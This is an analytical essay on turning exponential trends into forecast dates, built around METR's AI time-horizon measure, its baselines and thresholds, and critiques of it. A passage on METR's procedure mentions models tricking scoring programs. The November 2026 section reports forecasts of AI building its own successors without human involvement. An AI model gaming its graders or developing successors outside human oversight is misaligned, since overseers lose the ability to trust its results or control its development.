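# Forecasting dates from exponential growth: what a baseline and a growth rate must specify

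## The argument from an exponential trend to a date

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. Money at fixed compound interest grows this way, as does an epidemic in its early weeks. Technology forecasters use the pattern to estimate dates for things that do not exist yet. They find a measure of some technology that has doubled at a steady pace, assume the pace will hold, and calculate when the measure will reach a level they care about. The model for this reasoning is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. According to The Indian Express, the trend has lasted more than 50 years. The case forecasters argue about most today comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat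 Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models and charts the length of the tasks they can complete.

Exponential growth looks slow at first. Inference, a science review, compares two series that start at 1. One adds 10 at each step and the other doubles. After five steps, the first has reached 51 and the second 32. After ten, the first has reached 101 and the second 1,024.

Forecasters usually state the rate as a doubling time. The "rule of 72", which Kucharski explains in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, converts a percentage growth rate into a doubling time. Something that grows by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks. Ten doublings increase a quantity about a thousandfold.

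On an ordinary chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal amounts, an exponential curve looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. It becomes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. To forecast a date, a forecaster extends the line until it reaches the level of interest and reads off the date at that point.

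### The formula and a worked case

The same operation in algebra needs three inputs. The baseline is the measured starting value of the quantity on a stated date. The threshold is the value that the forecaster treats as the arrival of the capability. The third input is the doubling time. After a time t, the quantity equals

baseline × 2^(t / doubling time).

Set this equal to the threshold and divide both sides by the baseline. The ratio threshold / baseline now equals 2 raised to the number of doublings, and the base-2 logarithm recovers that number (log2 of 8 is 3, because three doublings turn 1 into 8). Multiply by the doubling time, add the result to the baseline date, and the formula is complete:

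crossing date = baseline date + doubling time × log2(threshold / baseline).

One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates the horizon by running models on software tasks for which the human completion time is known. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for 12 hours. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they can do.

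For the baseline, take Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, put the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, the longest of any model it had then measured. That is a convenient place to start, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The threshold is 167 hours, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, count as one month of work. The doubling time is 122 days, or four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's chart. (The pace depends on which models go into the fit. When METR (2026) released its enlarged task suite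 in January, it reported 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.)

Growing from 12 to 167 is a 13.9-fold increase, which takes log2(13.9) = 3.8 doublings. At 122 days per doubling, that is 463 days, so the crossing date falls in mid-May 2027.

Other thresholds give other dates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the software business, uses a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It extends lines fitted to many models, where the worked case starts from a single one, and it describes its dates as extrapolations that hold if the trend continues. Its four thresholds, put through the formula with the baseline and doubling time above, give these results:

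| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (workday) | −0.6 | late November 2025 |
| 40 hours (workweek) | 1.7 | early September 2026 |
| 167 hours (workmonth) | 3.8 | mid-May 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (workyear) | 7.4 | late July 2028 |

The negative number means that the line had already passed the eight-hour mark before the baseline date. When the workweek date arrived, METR had no reliable readings above 16 hours, so nobody could check the date against METR's suite. METR did not publish results on much longer tasks until 20 November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

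### Why a rate alone gives no date

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every equal interval, so it has no point where slow growth turns into fast growth. In the worked case, the horizon doubles every 122 days, whether it starts from two seconds or two hundred hours. People tend to see a knee in the curve on linear axes, but its position depends on the height of the chart. With a vertical axis that ends at 167 hours, the knee appears some months before May 2027, and extending the axis to 2,000 hours moves it 14 months later.

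The algebra shows why. Multiply the baseline by some factor k, and the new curve is the old one moved earlier by log2(k) doubling times:

k × baseline × 2^(t / d) = baseline × 2^((t + d × log2 k) / d), where d is the doubling time.

If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 24 hours, the crossing date is 122 days earlier, in mid-January 2027. If it was 6 hours, the date is later, in mid-September 2027. The curve has the same shape in both cases, so its shape can't show which baseline is correct. A doubling time of four months therefore doesn't imply any particular date unless the forecaster also specifies the quantity's value on a given day and the value that counts as arrival. Two forecasters who agree on the baseline and the doubling time will still disagree by almost two years if one sets the threshold at a workweek and the other at a workyear.

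### Five premises

An argument that moves from a doubling trend to the date of a capability relies on five claims.

1. The measure is meaningful: it tracks a real property of the technology, and a doubling near the top of the scale is the same kind of improvement as a doubling near the bottom.
2. The forecaster knows the baseline, meaning the value of the measure on a stated date.
3. The forecaster knows the growth rate.
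4. The rate stays constant from the baseline date to the crossing date.
5. The threshold marks the capability, so that a system which reaches this value can do what the forecaster says it will do.

These can fail separately, with different effects. A wrong baseline or growth rate moves the date. If the rate does not stay constant, the date may move a great deal, or the threshold may never be crossed. If the measure does not track the capability, or the threshold is badly chosen, the measure reaches the threshold on schedule but the capability is missing.

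Good evidence for one premise can leave another uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times, comparable in size to the spread between individual people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 122 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to almost five months of growth. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, also points to the uncertainty in the horizons, noting that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

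The link between the threshold and the capability has drawn objections from the start. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that readers took METR's paper as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, though the paper says little about such systems. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest, and that the gap is widening. Even if Naam's objection is entirely right, the chart would still be a correct record of benchmark results.

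### The argument at its strongest

Kwa and colleagues estimate that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Seven years later the figure was 12 hours, an increase by a factor of about 21,600, or 14.4 doublings. Reaching a working month, as in the worked case, would take 3.8 more. By this measure, the extrapolation is short. Even at the slower doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found over 2019–2025, a time horizon starting at 12 hours would reach a working month around the beginning of April 2028. Predicting that a working month will stay out of reach into the 2030s is the bolder claim, because it requires growth that has stayed roughly on trend through fourteen doublings to slow within the next four. Anyone who predicts this ought to be able to say what will cause the slowdown.

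Large errors in the baseline or the threshold also shift the date relatively little, because they affect it only through their logarithms. If METR's readings are ten times too high, the date is 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at the four-month pace. Kwa and colleagues write that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to AI agents that complete many of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. They are also more confident in the slope than in any model's position on the line, since a task suite that is too easy raises all the models' measurements together and leaves the slope about the same. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, named the slope and the extrapolated date for 167 hours as the numbers that mattered most. On the long-run trend of 2019–2025, that date was 2030.

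In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member describes forecasts that looked much too conservative a month later. The best horizon when they were made was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours.

All of this supports the growth rate well and reasonably addresses worries about the baseline. The assumption that the rate will stay constant has less support. A trend that has held for seven years may continue, but the record doesn't show why it has held, and a forecaster who knows why has much better grounds for extending it.

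### Kurzweil and Schrittwieser

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has offered the best-known explanation. His "law of accelerating returns", set out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and in a 2001 essay named after the law, treats technology as an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies better tools for the next and so speeds it up. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, with growth that starts out nearly exponential and then levels off, but he claims that another technology then takes over. He follows the price of computation through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and finds that the overall trend continued, with a doubling time that even shrank, as one technology replaced another.

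Kurzweil's dates are close to a direct use of the formula. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) measures the number of calculations per second that $1,000 will buy. The threshold is 10^16, his estimate of what it takes to match a human brain, and he expects the trend to reach it around 2020. Hardware of that power is not yet a thinking machine, so he allows more time for the software and predicts a computer that can pass for human in conversation in 2029. His "singularity", by which time machine intelligence vastly exceeds that of all people together, follows in 2045. The law of accelerating returns, if true, supports a constant or rising growth rate, but it does not show that 10^16 is the right threshold. An error in the threshold has a limited effect, however, because the date depends on its logarithm. If the brain needs ten times as many calculations per second, the date slips by a little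 over three years at one doubling a year.

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made the argument for a much shorter span in an essay on his website, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compares the reception of AI to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when commentators saw small case numbers and dismissed the growth rate. He says people see chatbots make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do serious work, although a year or two earlier it could not do the same tasks at all. Schrittwieser notes that the newest models lie on or above the trend line in METR's chart, and he extends the line to predict that models will complete a full eight-hour working day of tasks by mid-2026.

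METR's estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 138 minutes at the time. A time horizon of eight hours is 1.8 doublings from there, so at seven months per doubling the crossing comes in late August 2026, a little after his date. (METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours well before either date.) His two other forecasts are less closely tied to any exponential. He predicts that some model will match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models will often outperform experts by the end of 2027. For these he uses GDPval, an OpenAI test in which graders compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. A GDPval score is a percentage, so it cannot keep doubling. The essay gives a measure and a threshold for expert parity, but how fast scores will rise to that threshold is a matter of judgement.

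### The warnings of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Alarming forecasts followed within days, and Mother Jones collected several. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expected an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway cycle of AI systems building better AI systems) in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential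 RSI in 2027* also gave a "naive extrapolation", in which full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors without people) was perhaps less than a year away.

A speed-up of 1.9 means that a year now brings as much progress as 1.9 years used to, but this doesn't give a date unless we also know how much progress remains. If superintelligence was two years away at the old pace, it is now about a year away; if it was ten years away, it is still more than five. People who say "within a year" also assume that progress will keep accelerating. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, explains clearly that a better model does more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner and does more again. That may be so, but the date then depends on how steeply the speed rises and what score would count as "extreme superintelligence". The public evidence establishes neither.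 Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, and Mother Jones notes that OpenAI, on a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

### What growth bias does and does not support

Many people find forecasts like these absurd, but psychologists have found a reason to distrust that reaction. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to estimate intuitively how it would continue. People guessed far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth made the errors worse, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped. This tendency is called exponential growth bias.

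The worked case shows how such errors arise. Someone who sees the horizon go from 12 hours to 24 in four months, and expects another 12 hours every four months, will predict about 58 hours for mid-May 2027, where the formula gives 167. For late July 2028 the same person will predict about 100 hours instead of 2,000, an error of the size that Wagenaar and Sagaria observed. Mathematical training does not fully prevent such errors. In Uni Nova's *Even mathematicians sometimes get it wrong*, the mathematician Harbrecht works through an epidemic in which each case infects 3.5 others every four days. He admits to misjudging such growth himself, because once the increments are large, forgetting a single step makes the result badly wrong.

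So a feeling that 167 hours by next May is ridiculous is weak evidence against it, and a reason to do the arithmetic. This supports Kurzweil and Schrittwieser's complaint that people extend the recent past in a straight line. But Wagenaar and Sagaria chose the series in their experiments, so there was a correct continuation for participants to find. Forecasters and sceptics disagree about whether a technology will continue its series. The experiments provide no baseline, doubling time or threshold for AI, and their results would have been the same if AI progress had stopped in 2020.

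They also have little bearing on a critic who has used the formula. A critic who agrees that horizons double every 122 days, but puts the true baseline at 5 hours and the relevant threshold at 2,000 hours, gets a crossing date in December 2028. That critic may be wrong about the baseline or the threshold, but has not underestimated exponential growth.

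## What the growing number measures

The critic in that example disputes two points on METR's scale but accepts the scale itself. The first premise, that the measure is meaningful, is about whether the scale deserves that trust.

### Counted, estimated and chosen quantities

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. Doubling makes sense for this count because it is on what statisticians call a ratio scale, which has a true zero and on which equal ratios mean the same thing everywhere. A chip with two million transistors has twice as many as a chip with one million. The price of solar panels per watt is also on a ratio scale. Converting dollars to euros at a fixed rate multiplies every price by the same factor, so it doesn't change the halving time.

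The Celsius scale has no true zero. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same warming in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36%. Celsius is an interval scale because equal differences mean equal amounts of warming. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race.

METR estimates time horizons from test results, and a different statistical model can give different horizons from the same results. Journalists often compare METR's chart to Moore's law, as The Indian Express did in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, but Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which can be counted.

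Gregory Lewis sees a more basic problem. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), he argues that any claim about the speed of AI progress needs at least an interval scale of capability, and that none exists. A model with a higher benchmark score is probably more capable, but a small difference in score may reflect a very large difference in ability or almost none. For example, if the task is making scientific breakthroughs, the first few per cent of success would change the world and the rest would matter much less.

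Lewis is right that nobody has a unit of capability, but forecasting a date doesn't require one. To predict when models will reach 167 hours, a forecaster needs to know how the horizon will change over time, not how much "better" a 167-hour model is than a 12-hour one. His objection seriously weakens the forecast if equal steps on the scale take unequal amounts of progress, because then there is little reason to expect them to take equal time.

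Kurzweil's best-known chart, in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, rather than a counted quantity. One axis gives the time before the present and the other the time until the next milestone. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that change has been accelerating for billions of years. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled similar milestone data himself, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the line depends on the choice of milestones. People know the recent past in finer detail than the remote past, so almost any list will contain fewer milestones further back, and the chart will show change speeding up towards the list-maker's lifetime.

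### The same progress as a straight line

A benchmark can compare models only for a short time, because models that are too weak for it all score 0% and models that are strong enough all score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks in one statistical framework. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes each model's resulting score as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

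The index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's figure as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure, from an internal version of the index, is 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Time horizons were doubling every few months over the same period. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to the pace of METR's chart.

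Two commentators may look at the same models and call AI progress linear in one case and exponential in the other, and both can be right. The base-2 logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity is log2(baseline) + t / doubling time, which rises by the same amount every month. An index that behaves like the logarithm of the horizon therefore climbs in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially.

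Relabelling the scale in this way hardly moves the crossing date. The 3.8 doublings of the worked case are 19 points on the index. At 14 points a year that takes a little over 16 months, so the crossing date is mid-June 2027, a month later than before. (This applies the five-point rule to the 50% horizon, though it comes from the 80% horizon. METR finds very similar trends for both.)

Percentage changes in the index are meaningless. A rise from 150 to 164 points is 9%, but Epoch could subtract 100 from every score without losing any information, and the same rise would then be 28%.

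The date does change if the forecaster extends the hours themselves in a straight line, as people with exponential growth bias tend to do. Choosing a scale therefore involves a claim about what will stay steady. METR defends its choice by showing that, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

### Shares cannot keep doubling

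Some widely quoted numbers about AI are shares, and a share can double only a few times. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of coding agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubles in seven months, from 23% in March to 46% in October. Another doubling would give 92%, and the one after that an impossible 184%. Similarly, once AI writes more than 50% of a company's code, that share cannot double again, however fast the AI improves, and the formula for the crossing date no longer applies.

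Odds, unlike success rates, have no ceiling, so they can keep doubling indefinitely. A success rate of 23% means odds of 0.30 (23 successes to 77 failures), and 46% means odds of 0.85, nearly three times as high. From 46%, three more doublings of the odds raise the success rate to 63%, 77% and 87%.

The choice of scale also affects which tasks seem to have improved most. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. That is a slightly smaller gain in percentage points than on the shorter tasks (22 against 23), but the success rate grew by a larger factor (2.7 against 2.0), as did the odds of success (3.6 against 2.9). Some of the change may not come from the models. According to the ixbt.com report, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved.

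### How METR arrives at a horizon

METR converts success rates into hours, which do have a true zero. The procedure has five steps.

1. METR assembles tasks. Its suite of January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people anything from seconds to about 30 hours. Each task comes with instructions, a place for the solution and a program that scores it.
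2. METR times people on the tasks. It pays skilled professionals, who get the same instructions as the AI and typically make about four attempts per task between them. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's value.
3. METR runs each AI model on the tasks, six times per task, with a limit on time and on the amount of text. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program.
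4. METR fits a logistic curve for each model. The curve gives the probability p that the model succeeds on a task that takes people a time t: log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t). The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A more capable model has a higher curve, and β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.
5. METR reads off the time at which the curve passes through 50%. The odds there are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

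Suppose, using invented values, that α is 3 and β is 0.5, with t in minutes. The 50% horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. For 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, the natural logarithm of the odds is 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((3 − 1.39) / 0.5), or about nine minutes. The same curve gives both horizons, so a forecaster has to say which one the threshold refers to.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and the model's chance of success on any one task can be far from even. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon (those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours), always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

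METR adds release dates only when it draws the chart, so the procedure does not force the horizons onto a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed. They are concerned about the assumption in the term β × log2(t) that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

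### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption by reanalysing METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They started with a variant of METR's method in which all the AI models share one β, then fitted two alternatives.

Model 1 replaces log2(t) with a flexible curve, f(log2(t)), that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is the same for every AI model. It cannot decrease, but otherwise the data determine its shape.

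Model 2 also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, which is the sum of the value of f for the task's length, a deviation for its family of similar tasks, and a deviation for the task itself. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty. The approach comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Model 2 also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one AI model on one task to end the same way. In METR's data, all the runs ended the same way in 83% of the sets, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

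Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method on four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and both new models beat the baseline on all twelve. The evidence comes from the pooled results, because the difference for most individual AI models is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the gain comes from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4.

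The reason is the shape of f, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. An AI model that can just manage two-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to manage half-hour tasks, which greatly lengthens its horizon. From 30 minutes to 5 hours, difficulty rises steadily with length, so the model has to become much more capable to extend its horizon that far. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and equally tall on METR's chart.

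This weakens one part of the case for extrapolation. Almost four of the 14.4 doublings from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 lie between 2 and 30 minutes. Those doublings were easier to achieve than the others, so the record has fewer comparable doublings than 14.4. The worked case hardly changes, because the three methods nearly agree on the strongest AI models and 12 hours is well above the flat stretch.

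Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI model's estimated ability without converting it to hours. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore reflect steady growth in ability more faithfully than growth in task length. That steady growth only partly helps a forecaster, because a threshold of 167 hours is a task length, and METR's 228 tasks stop at around 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly linear relationship must continue for longer tasks. If f is flat again between a week and a month, models will jump across that range soon after they reach a week. If f is steep there, the horizon will appear to stall, and either could happen without any change in the pace of AI progress.

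### Witkin's objections to the tasks and the people

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks resemble real work and that METR measured the human times well. The writer Nathan Witkin accepts neither assumption, and argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

He begins with the tasks. A program has to be able to score them, so they have clear right answers. They involve no other people or agents, seldom punish a single mistake, and take place in surroundings that stay still until the model acts. METR's original paper listed these differences itself and rated tasks for "messiness". No model in it succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this the headline result. (The newest of those models date from early 2025.)

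Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. In the original suite, 97 of the 170 tasks came from a collection named HCAST, and about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the suite. Of those, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions.

He criticizes the human times most harshly. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional network. For the 97 HCAST tasks it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, many by the same people. It also paid by the hour, so a slow tester earned more.

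METR addresses several of these points on its time-horizon page, without naming Witkin. It agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones, and it says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different absolute levels. It says its testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It also concedes that an expert who already knows the project would probably take less time than its testers did. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. METR does not discuss public solutions there.

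The complaint about pay is weaker than it looks because, as Witkin himself reports, METR also paid a bonus to the fastest successful tester on each task. The bonus was the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all testers spent on the task. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, that is $320, and a tester who gave it up would have to spend four extra hours on the task to earn it back. The bonus gives little reason to hurry to a tester who has no hope of being fastest.

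An error's effect on a forecast depends mainly on whether it affects all tasks alike. If testers are slow on every task, all the horizons are too high by the same factor, which shifts the forecast date but not the growth rate. ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, or six to ten weeks of growth at the four-month doubling pace.

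An error that grows with task length is worse, since it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one such bias, which cannot be tested with the public data: if stronger testers took on the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the chart understates the growth. The chart could also overstate the growth if newer models have memorised more public solutions than older ones. Witkin gives good reasons to distrust the level of the chart, but he has shown less about the trend, because a fault can imitate exponential growth only if it changes over time or with task length.

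### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Scores on an ordinary benchmark predictably level off as they approach its ceiling. Lee follows the scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%. Judged by MMLU alone, AI progress would seem to have nearly stopped.

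A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can't estimate it precisely once its tasks become too easy. To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on which the model succeeds and longer ones on which it mostly fails. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, curves that cross 50% at very different task lengths can all fit the results. The estimate can still go up, but its uncertainty becomes very large. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then 14 and a half hours, to something like eight or twenty hours.

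The obvious solution is to use longer tasks. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to attempt one.

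### The longer tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 added such tasks. According to Newsroom America, they would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. METR also ran separate tests of judgement, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is rough and third-hand, but it is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR's earlier readings became unreliable.

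The new tasks bring the measurement closer to the thresholds that forecasters care about, but they also make it depend more on estimated task lengths. METR had to use expert estimates for 29% of the tasks in its January suite, and it estimated the lengths of the added tasks. As tasks get longer, more of the scale is likely to consist of judgements about how long people would take. If experts estimate 80 hours for a task that takes 40, the models that solve it gain an extra doubling, or four months of apparent progress. Because the estimates are concentrated at the top of the scale, such an error would change the slope as well as the level.

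A new suite also changes the measured horizons of old models. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In April 2026, after METR had enlarged its suite and corrected an error in its analysis, Lee gave the figure as three hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes changes like this mainly to the different tasks and random noise. A forecaster who takes an old model's horizon from one suite and a new model's from another will count part of the difference between suites as progress.

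The line in the worked case reached 40 hours in early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The agreement is encouraging, but this first comparison is loose because "about a working week" could mean 30 hours or 50, and those values are three months apart at the four-month pace.

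## What a baseline is and how much depends on it

People who work on AI use the word "baseline" for the starting value of a forecast, such as the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, and for two other things.

In a claim of acceleration, the baseline is a period of time. Someone who says that AI now improves twice as fast is comparing today's pace with the pace in an earlier reference period. A reference period provides a growth rate but not a starting level.

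In testing, the baseline is human performance. METR's staff "baseline" a task by timing people on it. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest.

Two figures from Anthropic in October 2026 show how far apart these senses are. In informal polls, staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That compares them with people working unaided. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the recent growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores with their growth in a reference period. The two can both be right. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that an experiment which now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. (METR considered the polls very weak evidence in any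 case, Infobae reports.)

### What a bare rate leaves out

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. A reader can calculate from this only that the quantity grows 3.3-fold in a year. The sentence omits both today's value and the measure. METR's seven months was the doubling time for the length of tasks, but "good" has no unit.

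"Doubling every few months" is even less precise. A 12-hour horizon reaches 167 hours in about 11 months if "few" means three, and in about 27 months if it means seven.

"Twice as fast" also omits the old pace. If the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles every three and a half, it grows from 12 to 167 hours in 13 months. If the old doubling time was four months and the new one is two, the same growth takes less than eight months.

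The phrase is also easy to misread when two sources use it for different periods. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's study compares Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so most of Epoch's fast period falls within METR's slow period. A reader who remembers only "twice as fast" may think that METR confirmed Epoch's finding, when METR was describing a further acceleration. It would also be a mistake to multiply the two figures and conclude that AI now improves 3.6 times as fast as in 2023, because Epoch tracks the best score by any developer, while METR tracked only Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the index.

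### How an error moves the date

A baseline that is k times too high makes the predicted crossing date log2(k) doubling times too early, because it moves the whole curve. The error in days is the same whether the threshold is a working week or a working year, but it depends on the doubling time. A baseline that is twice too high makes the date 122 days too early at the recent pace and 207 days too early at the pace of 2019–2025.

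For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours has a large effect:

| Baseline on 5 February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | mid-October 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | mid-May 2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | mid-July 2026 |

Every row uses a doubling time of 122 days, yet the earliest and latest dates are 15 months apart. The forecast takes the same 15 months to reach its central date, so the baseline matters a great deal for a threshold this close.

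The interval runs from ten months before the central date to five months after it. METR's suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the 66-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task that could have tested it.

Later readings can help correct a baseline. At 122 days per doubling, a start at 66 hours implies about 220 hours by early September 2026, and a start at 5 hours implies 16 or 17. A rough report that GPT-6 Astra could then manage about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, is well above the lower projection and well below the higher one. This evidence is weak because it assumes the doubling time and relies on a second-hand figure for another company's model, but it makes both extreme baselines less likely.

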